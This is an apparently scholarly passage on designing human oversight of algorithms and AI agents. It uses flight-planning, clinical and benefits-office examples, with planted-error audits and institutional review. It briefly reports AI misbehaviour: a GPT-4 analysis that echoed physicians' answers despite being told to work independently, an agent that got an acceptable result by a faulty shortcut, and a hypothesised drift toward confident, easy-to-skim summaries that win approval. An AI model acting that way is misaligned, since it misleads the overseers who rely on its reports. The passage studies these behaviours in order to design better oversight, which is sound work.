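Airliners often have to change route in the air because of storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a planning program on 30 airline pilots, ten for each. All three versions showed the same map and weather, and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route.

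- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route point by point.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the program also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot dealt with the same four storms.

| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
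|---|---|---|---|
| Storm 1: chose the program's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Storm 2: went north, the more efficient way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Storm 3: chose the program's route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Storm 4: went north, one of two defensible ways | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the third storm, the program treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms that might have grown together. Four pilots with the automatic version accepted this route, compared with one of the pilots who sketched. With only ten pilots in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

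How the pilots reached their choices is more informative. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the storm, more than in either of the other groups, so they didn't accept the program's answer blindly. Several of them found a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and chose the program's route without asking whether the storms beside it might move. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

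The first storm suggests why the designs had different effects. To draw a route, the sketching pilots had to choose each next point, so they zoomed in on the map. At one junction they saw that the short way passed close to the forecast storm, and some asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Every pilot could have zoomed in, but only the sketching version made this a normal part of the work.

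Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second storm, four sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. In the third storm, one sketching pilot went so far around that he used 24% more fuel than a reasonable route needed. Another drew the dangerous route himself, because he chose each point by its distance from the nearest storm and never compared whole routes. Layton and colleagues conclude that keeping the person involved is too simple a rule for designers, since it doesn't ensure even a satisfactory choice.

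### When the machine criticises

In a critiquing system, or critic, the person first works out a partial or complete answer, and the program then points out possible problems with it. An introduction to these systems by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends them for open-ended work, because a critic can be useful with limited knowledge and the person still makes the decision. A program that contains only the income rules can alert a caseworker that she has left out the March payslip. To recommend granting or refusing the claim, it would also have to determine whether the claimant's letter gives good cause for being late.

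Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic on a laboratory task. Before a transfusion, technologists have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, since some would attack the donor's blood. Across four test cases, technologists who used the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer than a group without support (*p* < 0.000005), though the *p*-value doesn't show how large the improvement was.

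This study and the flight study differ too much to show that machines should criticise rather than propose. Guerlain and colleagues compared working with a critic to working without help, while Layton and colleagues compared three kinds of help. The tasks also differed. Technologists identifying antibodies can reason from test results towards a right answer, whereas pilots had to guess how storms would develop. To compare the two designs fairly, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases and underlying software.

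A critic may also lead a caseworker to abandon a correct decision, and she may take a lack of objections as approval. Participants in Skitka's flight simulations similarly missed events that the aid didn't flag. A critic that checks income but not letters should therefore list the checks it has run.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing requires less of the software, which only has to withhold its answer until the person has recorded their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that procedures of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI. But in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the physicians who answered first did worse than the others when the AI was always wrong.

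Reducing overreliance doesn't always improve decisions. Suppose forcing leads the agency's caseworkers to correct 55% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, but also to reverse 6% of correct ones instead of 4%. In an experiment where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, they would correct 75 more errors and reverse only ten more correct recommendations. In the benefits office, where 50 in 1,000 are wrong, they would correct about eight more errors but reverse 19 more correct recommendations, so a change that improved decisions in the experiment would make them worse in the office.

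This can't explain the heart-sound result, because the AI there was always wrong and more independence could only have helped. Those physicians had lost confidence in their first answers. Forcing may therefore help mainly when people have good reason to stand by what they wrote down, but nobody has shown this directly.

Accuracy is one reason to ask for an independent answer. Schlicker and colleagues point out that answering independently may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case.

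### Both orders in one trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that both gave an independent answer and acted as a critic, and compared having the clinician or the AI go first. The team used a version of GPT-4 without retraining it, and gave it detailed instructions to analyse a case independently and then produce a table of possible diagnoses. The table showed who had proposed each diagnosis (the clinician, the AI or both) and the evidence for and against it. Clinicians could then question the AI before submitting their final answers.

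Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five people to one of two orders. In one, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own (108 cases). In the other, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers (146 cases). Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

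| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| AI alone (30 answers) | 87% (the abstract gives 90%, close to the median) |

Both orders improved on unaided answers, and the three-point difference between them could be chance (*p* = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would decide a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Neither group beat the AI alone. The trial therefore found what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation, but not synergy.

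The unaided baseline was the score of the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. They then looked at each case again, so some of their seven-point gain may have come from reconsidering it. After seeing the analysis, they scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lower in 8%.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and found that an ordinary chatbot brought no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the difference. That is plausible, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and their participants had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used a generative tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The new trial also had no planted errors, so it shows that physicians can benefit from an AI that is usually right, but not that they would notice when it was wrong.

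The transcripts revealed a fault in the design. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the same conversation. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, but it didn't always do so. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each order. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had not. A second opinion that partly repeats the first is a weak check, and their agreement may make the physician more confident for no good reason.

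In the benefits office, engineers could prevent this by running the algorithm and storing its answer before the caseworker types anything. The trial could not have done so as easily within a single chat, but an instruction to be independent was clearly not enough.

Answering first also took longer, averaging 723 seconds per case among physicians who followed the procedure, compared with 631 when the AI went first. In the benefits office, where caseworkers have 12 minutes for each claim, an extra minute and a half would use about an eighth of that time.

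### Dividing the work

The sketching version of the flight planner was an early test of dividing a task between a person and a computer. The pilot chose the path, and the program worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival times. This kept pilots thinking about storms but left them to search for a route, which the computer could do better, as the headwinds in the second storm showed. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer do more of the searching and the person more of the comparing. The program could find the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it, and the pilot would choose between them. They speculate that this would keep pilots involved, but warn that pilots might fix on the two suggestions and miss a better third route.

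For a late claim, the equivalent would be to present the strongest case for granting it and the strongest case for refusing it, each with its documents. The caseworker would have to compare the two cases, which she doesn't have to do when the screen shows only "refuse". The pooled experiments offer only tentative support for dividing work, and none shows which division is best for a particular office.

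Designers can also divide the cases between the model and people. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), who trained a model to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They first measured where human pathologists tended to make mistakes, then trained the model to be strongest there and to learn when to ask a person. Unlike flagging the cases in which an ordinary model is unsure, this training aims to keep the model's errors from overlapping with people's. But the method needs good records of people's mistakes, which the benefits agency doesn't have, and the records would go out of date when the staff changed.

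People who oversee AI also have views about which cases they should get. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases where a point could matter. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

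Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. A reviewer who follows her preferences might miss errors, especially if she prefers easy cases. Checking borderline claims might also miss errors. If the algorithm misreads a payslip and records a poor claimant's income as far above the limit, her claim will look like an easy refusal. But people who find a job pointless are unlikely to do it carefully for long. Faas and colleagues argue that overseers also need to know what their role is, understand how the AI reaches its output, contribute something that matters, and talk to colleagues.

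### Showing evidence, uncertainty and reasons

A screen that shows documents without a verdict avoids giving the caseworker an answer to defend, but she may still not look at the right document. In the study by Layton and colleagues, some pilots planned the first part of a flight from the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without realising which map was on the screen, and others did not know how to read the wind charts. Layton and colleagues recommend showing less data, combining what bears on one question, and making the consequences of the data obvious. A caseworker would probably get more from a single line showing that the declared income and the payslips differ by £200 a month than from ten scanned documents.

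Where and when a system displays its output also matters. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, built a program that prepares the slides for clinicians' decision meetings and unobtrusively includes a machine's prognosis. Their field evaluation suggested that this would make clinicians more likely to come across the prognosis and accept it. That is useful because clinicians can't benefit from a tool they never open, but they could accept a prognosis without judging it well. An unobtrusive display might even make a wrong prognosis harder to question.

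A display of uncertainty can help only if it separates good answers from bad ones. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will give well-calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked "90% sure" are right. But in the benefits office, where 95% of recommendations are correct, a program could be perfectly calibrated by marking every claim "95% sure". A caseworker could not use those numbers to find the 50 wrong recommendations. She needs the errors to receive noticeably lower numbers than the rest.

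Explanations have a similar limit. In the pooled experiments, they were associated with better results mainly when participants also learned the right answers, so a caseworker who never learns how her refusals turned out may gain little from reading the program's reasons. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of human and AI decision-making, of which only six gave people the right answers afterwards. Most experiments therefore tested explanations in conditions where people would struggle to learn which to believe.

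*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that many studies miss other kinds of value in clinical AI because they judge it by trust, reliance, acceptance or accuracy on the task it was trained for. An evidence display might not change how accurate the benefits office is but still help caseworkers explain refusals, which would matter to the woman who filed late. An agency that wants this benefit should measure it separately from accuracy, because better explanations would not excuse more errors.

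### A machine that people can see into and redirect

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2004 that people can work with a machine as a team only if they can see its state and redirect it. Both requirements apply to every design in the table, and the two trials in which people worked most closely with software show how the software can fail to meet them.

Everett and colleagues' AI left out the joint table of diagnoses in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first. It sometimes gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same case. It also described one patient as having a fever when her temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and corrected this when the physician objected. Physicians could see that the table was missing and could check the temperature, but they could not see that their own answers had influenced the AI's analysis, so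 they had no reason to discount it.

The flight planner was easier to redirect, since pilots with the automatic version could change its limits and get another route. In the third storm, allowing light turbulence and rain would have made the program propose the safer western route, but four of the ten pilots still chose the dangerous one. The ability to redirect a machine helps only people who notice a reason to use it, and the program's map did not show that its route depended on a perfect forecast.

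### The benefits office, redesigned

The following design for the invented agency is illustrative, and nobody has tested it.

1. Software compares the documents in each claim, and the algorithm assesses the claim and stores its answer. The agency pays at once the 600 claims that the algorithm would grant and that contain no conflicts. Caseworkers receive the 300 it would refuse and 100 possible grants with a conflict, such as a missing payslip. With 200 staff hours a week, they have 30 minutes for each.
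2. The caseworker opens a claim and sees the income calculation, with each figure beside the payslip it came from. The screen points out what she used to notice when she added up the payslips herself, such as a missing month or a sudden fall in hours. It doesn't show the algorithm's answer.
3. She reads the claimant's letters, settles the questions that the rules leave to judgment, and drafts a decision that names the rule and the facts. If she intends to refuse, she phones the claimant first.
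4. The software then compares her draft with the rules and the stored answer. It raises specific objections, each with a document to open, and lists what it has not checked, such as the letters.
5. If she finds that the software has misread a payslip, she corrects the figure and the software recalculates. It also finds other claims with payslips in the same layout, including any it is about to pay, and sends them to a caseworker.
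6. She later learns how appeals against her decisions ended, and what colleagues decided when they re-examined a sample of her claims.

This design has weaknesses. The caseworker will soon work out that the algorithm would refuse three-quarters of the claims she sees, which is a kind of recommendation. Mixing in some claims it would grant would weaken the hint but take up her time. Nobody reads the 600 claims that go straight through, so the agency would need the legal authority to pay them automatically and auditors to check a sample. Thirty minutes may also be too short for the file, the draft, the objections and a phone call.

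### How to tell whether it works

The agency can compare the redesign, the old checkpoint and the algorithm alone by counting the overrides that made a decision right and subtracting those that made one wrong. The algorithm alone scores zero because it has no overrides. Each claim is either granted or refused, so when the final decision differs from the algorithm's stored answer, exactly one of them is right. An independent panel can determine which by re-deciding those claims without knowing who chose which answer.

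Suppose that 40 of the algorithm's 50 weekly errors are among the 400 claims that caseworkers receive.

| Arrangement | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Net score | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Old checkpoint | 20 | 38 | −18 | 68 |
| Redesign, with caseworkers no better than before | 16 | 14 | +2 | 48 |
| Redesign, with caseworkers who correct 60% of errors and reverse 3% of correct answers | 24 | 11 | +13 | 37 |

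The redesign is better than the algorithm alone if its net score is reliably above zero, and better than the old checkpoint if it scores reliably higher on similar claims with the same staff hours. To make the claims similar, the agency should assign them at random to the redesign and the old checkpoint. If a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant, each override should count in proportion to the harm it removes or adds. For example, if a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant and 25 of the 40 errors are wrongful refusals, the old checkpoint scores −86 and the two versions of the redesign score +28 and +63.

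In the third row, the caseworkers are no better at judging claims, and the office improves only because they see fewer of them. An agency that tested only the whole package might credit the critic with a gain that came entirely from the routing, so it should also test the same routing with the old screen. If both score the same, it doesn't need to build a critic.

If caseworkers did as well as in the last row, a trial would need about 1,600 claims under the new design to have an 80% chance of showing an advantage over the algorithm alone. The office would process that many in less than two weeks, and the panel would re-decide fewer than 60 of them. But the agency would use about 15 staff hours for each error it avoided, and would probably need another reason, such as giving claimants a hearing, to justify the caseworkers' time.

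A two-week trial would also test the caseworkers when they were most alert, while the screen was new and they still remembered how to decide a claim alone. The agency should repeat the comparison after a year and include recruits who have used only the new screen.

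## Organising oversight beyond the individual reviewer

A careful trial of the benefits agency's new screen would not establish whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. The trial would also last only a few weeks, while the algorithm may run for years. Someone other than the caseworker has to decide whether to use the algorithm, and someone has to notice if caseworkers later stop checking its output.

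### Justification and approval before use

Green thinks that research may improve human review. But he argues that even if reviewers caught every mistake, it would still be wrong for an agency to use an algorithm that violates human rights or entrenches inequality, and that the reviewers' success would make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should stop. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing and then win public approval.

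The written report has to answer two questions. One is whether the algorithm belongs in this decision. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, outsiders can inspect its code and training data, and the outcome it predicts can be properly measured. The tests should be stronger when the consequences are more serious. The table gives his default for each combination of discretion and trustworthiness.

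| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, entirely or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The benefits office makes several of these types of decision. Adding up payslips and comparing the total with a fixed limit takes little discretion, so a well-tested algorithm could do it. Deciding whether a son's illness excuses a late claim takes a lot, so a caseworker should do it. A score that predicts fraud would probably count as untrustworthy, because the agency's records show only the fraud it caught. An accusation of fraud also requires a judgment about intent, so people should make it without an algorithm. If the agency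 wrote a single report on "the algorithm", it could easily miss these differences.

The other question is whether people and the algorithm work well together. Green wants developers to test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if the tests suggest that decisions will improve and that people can do the checking. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring the tool afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Until the agency shows otherwise, Green would assume that human review doesn't work.

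The office's present checkpoint would fail this test. Suppose caseworkers without the algorithm get 120 of the 1,000 weekly claims wrong. With it they get 68 wrong, so the agency can show that the algorithm improves their decisions. But it can't show that they oversee the algorithm effectively, because the algorithm alone gets only 50 wrong, which means they introduce more errors than they correct. The agency would have to redesign the task and test it again, let the algorithm decide the claims that need little discretion, or stop using it.

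In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants a surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The city council then discusses the report at an open meeting and votes on it. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and explains how the final rule responds to them.

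None of the policies Green surveyed required an agency to get public approval or to test how people work with an algorithm before using it. He bases his case for change on evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. He offers no evidence that public approval leads agencies to choose better algorithms, and he calls robust public participation an open challenge.

### Three layers while the system runs

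Gaube and colleagues cover the period after adoption. In each of their three layers (real-time, systemic and compliance), overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. They can also pass a problem to another layer. The team turned this into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis.

In the hiring example, applicants record themselves answering interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite, but may ignore them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse when English isn't the applicant's first language, so a good applicant may get a low score.

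| Layer | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant, with a warning tool | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Accuracy, fairness measures, and changes in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether a problem is unfair, stop the scoring, and suggest a fix |

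Suppose the tool warns the manager about the sound in one applicant's video. She watches it, judges the answers herself and reports the problem. The technician then finds that scores have fallen for non-native speakers across all vacancies, and stops the scoring. The compliance officer decides whether this amounts to discrimination and what has to change before the scoring resumes.

When the team wrote down the roles for this example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The finished template doesn't fully remove that risk. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring, but the instructions leave the decision to their training and discretion, so neither has to act at any particular figure. Air traffic control has firmer rules, and a software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident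 before controllers use it.

Team members who knew each field filled in the templates themselves, and they didn't compare organisations that used the scheme with those that didn't. The examples therefore suggest that writing down who does what can expose gaps, but they don't show that the layers prevent harm.

### Faults that a single reviewer cannot see

Many algorithms get worse as the world changes, which engineers call drift. Suppose that employers gradually change the layout of their payslips, and the algorithm's errors at the benefits office rise from 50 a week to 80. If the five caseworkers go on correcting 40% of errors and reversing 4% of correct recommendations, each will make about 14 overrides a week instead of 12. A caseworker would hardly notice, since her weekly total normally varies by more than that. An analyst looking at the whole office would see overrides rise from about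 232 in four weeks to about 275. That total seldom varies by more than 30 by chance, so the analyst would have good reason to investigate.

It is just as hard for a single reviewer to notice that a system makes more errors for one group than another. Suppose the interview software wrongly gives low scores to 5% of 800 native English speakers and 15% of 200 other applicants. A manager who handles 50 of the applicants would see about two wrong scores among the 40 native speakers and one or two among the other ten, too few to reveal a pattern. The technician could find the difference across all 1,000 applicants, but only with a sample of interviews that people had scored without the software. The technician couldn't tell from average scores alone whether the software misjudged one group or its members were less suited to the jobs.

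The layers also depend on each other. If the caseworkers stopped reading claims, their overrides would not rise when the algorithm got worse, and the analyst's totals would look reassuring. The agency therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the caseworkers' decisions.

### Testing whether reviewers still check

One source of such evidence is a planted error, a wrong recommendation that managers insert on purpose to see whether a reviewer catches it. Experiments on automation bias use this method, and the faulty scores in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident. In airport security, software routinely inserts artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener stops the bag. This shows that a busy checkpoint can test screeners on the job, but not that the tests make them better. A weapon is also visible in the X-ray, whereas a claimant's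 file may contain no sign that a refusal was wrong.

The benefits office could take old claims whose right answers an independent panel had settled, attach wrong recommendations, and slip ten a week into the queue. It would have to make sure that no decision on these claims reached a claimant. After five weeks, each caseworker would have seen ten. Someone who normally catches 40% of errors would miss all ten only about six times in 1,000, so the test would soon identify a caseworker who approves everything. Measuring what share of errors each of the others catches would take much longer. Estimating the share caught by the office as a whole to within ten percentage points would take about 100 planted errors, or ten weeks.

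If managers rewarded the office's caseworkers for catching planted errors, the caseworkers might become more suspicious of all recommendations. They could raise their catch rate from 40% to 70% that way, but they would wrongly change so many correct recommendations that the office would make more than twice as many errors as before. The agency should therefore also plant recommendations that look odd but are right.

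Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge staff. They also suggest tracking how long reviews take. Reviewers may be losing attention if they get faster while approving as much as ever, if they spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial would have stood out. Less extreme figures are ambiguous, because a caseworker may get faster through experience.

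In blind re-review, a second caseworker decides a sample of finished claims without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This can find errors that nobody thought to plant. If the office re-examined 100 of its unchanged decisions every week for 13 weeks, it would find about 41 errors and could estimate the true error rate at roughly 2% to 4%. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take up most of one full-time job. The sample should also include overrides, since reviewing only unchanged decisions can't show how many correct recommendations caseworkers reversed.

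The audit of Michigan's fraud accusations showed that re-examining decisions can expose failing review, but it came only after the state had taken people's money. A second reviewer can also miss errors, because two caseworkers with the same training may misunderstand the same rule. The panel that settles their disagreements should therefore sometimes examine claims on which they agree.

The results are also useful to the caseworkers, because a random sample shows them ordinary mistakes that do not appear in successful appeals. The pooled experiments provide only tentative evidence that such feedback helps.

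### Protected time and authority

If the tests show that review is failing because of the caseload, more warnings probably won't fix it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for decisions that affect safety, along with access to the original evidence, a named person responsible for the whole system, and thresholds at which the organisation must stop using it.

If the benefits office required at least 12 minutes per claim and claims rose to 1,300 a week in a busy month, its five caseworkers could still decide only 1,000, and 300 claimants would have to wait. The delay would hurt those claimants, but managers, claimants and politicians would see the queue and could press for more staff. Without the minimum, the caseworkers would probably decide all 1,300 at about nine minutes each, and nobody outside the office would know that scrutiny had fallen. Similarly, at the software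 company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved far more changes without comment as the volume grew.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalised. Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets that reward volume, and would not let people check outputs they gain from approving. At naviHealth, if the newsletter's account is right, the employer's target made it risky for staff to depart from the prediction.

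The evidence for protected time and authority comes mostly from comparing cases such as Cigna and Allegheny County, which differ in many other ways. An agency could produce better evidence fairly easily by assigning caseworkers at random to light or heavy caseloads and comparing the two groups' results on planted errors and re-reviewed claims.

### Supervising AI agents

A reviewer's job changes when the machine does more than recommend. An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan, and carries it out by running programs, editing files or using other software. An agent handling whole claims for the agency would open the documents, email an employer about a missing payslip, update the claimant's record and send the decision. If that took 50 steps and each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the agent would finish without an error only about 60% of the time.

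If the caseworkers approved every step of 1,000 claims, they would have 50,000 approvals to make each week and about 14 seconds for each. They could approve only the plan, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a payment request with the wrong account number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes many steps, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. The agent could then draft emails without approval, while a caseworker approved every refusal and every change to a claimant's bank details.

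Checking the final result has its own weakness, because a faulty method can produce an acceptable answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers gave agents routine tasks to see whether they would use scientifically acceptable methods. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered only by going through its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. An agent in the benefits office might reach the right decision from the wrong month's payslip, and get the next claim wrong by the same method.

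Reviewing the steps a system took can take longer than doing the task oneself. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent classified a walking fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the plot could look fine even if every label was one video frame off, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. A simple check like this is useful if the person relying on it knows which faults it misses.

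Passi and Singh conclude that people need to know a system's limits, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in early enough. They found that agent builders mostly provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to judge when to step in. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Before adopting an agent, organisations should secure access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment. They should also specify who can halt the agent, cancel its passwords or require it to repeat its work, and give those people time to do so.

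These recommendations draw on fieldwork in one laboratory, interviews with people who build and use agents, and earlier research. The biologists were looking for failures and mostly examined the agents' work afterwards, so the cases reveal more about auditing than about watching an agent as it works. They show that a correct-looking result can come from a bad method, but not how often this happens or whether the recommendations would prevent it.

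Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them. Reviewers' skills may also decline as the agent takes over the work, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. Their position paper draws on older research on automation, early studies of AI use and developers' accounts of their own work. They didn't test their proposals, and the complete loop remains a hypothesis.

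If they are right, another recommendation in the Singapore document becomes harder to apply, that organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A high approval rate might mean that the agent is reliable or that its users have stopped reading. The agency would therefore do better to base an agent's freedom on the results of planted-error tests and second reviews of claims than on its approval rate.

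### Ceremony, delay and the individual claimant

A council can approve a report as carelessly as a caseworker can approve a claim. The agency writes the report on its own project, the councillors may not understand the tests, and perhaps nobody looks at the report again after the vote. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic in this way. Uber filmed all its safety drivers, which gave it an institutional check on them, but it seldom watched the recordings.

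Unlike a signature, a written report can contain promises that others can test. The agency might promise that caseworkers will spend at least 12 minutes on each claim and catch at least half of the planted errors. If the council's approval expired after two years unless the agency published its results, the agency would find it harder to treat the report as a formality. This still depends on someone outside the agency reading the results and having the power to withdraw approval.

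The process is also slow, and delay can do harm. If caseworkers alone get 120 claims wrong a week and the best version of the redesigned office would get 37 wrong, every six months of deliberation results in more than 2,000 avoidable errors. But an agency can't know in advance that its system will perform that well, and Michigan's false accusations show the harm that haste can do. Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses. The council could also approve limits, such as which claims the algorithm may decide and how many errors it may make, so that an analyst could fix a payslip fault without waiting for a vote.

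The most serious objection concerns the woman who filed late because her son was in hospital. Neither the council's vote nor the analyst's totals will reopen her claim, and even the compliance layer treats complaints mainly as signs that the system needs to change. She needs a person who can hear her reasons and reverse the decision, and she may have a legal right to one if the decision was fully automated and the GDPR applies. Such hearings also help the agency, because if several claimants mention hospital stays, it learns that its data leaves them out.

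Each level can catch things that the others miss. Suppose the payslip fault causes 30 extra wrongful refusals a week. The council approved the algorithm before employers changed their payslips, so it could not have foreseen the fault. Caseworkers who correct 40% of errors would fix 12 of the 30 and leave 18 each week, or more than 900 a year. An analyst who noticed the rise after four weeks could have the algorithm corrected and the affected claims reopened. By then 72 families would have received a wrongful refusal, compared with 120 if no caseworker had checked the claims. Those families would get their money late, and any that couldn't pay the rent would still need to reach someone who had the file and could change the decision that day.
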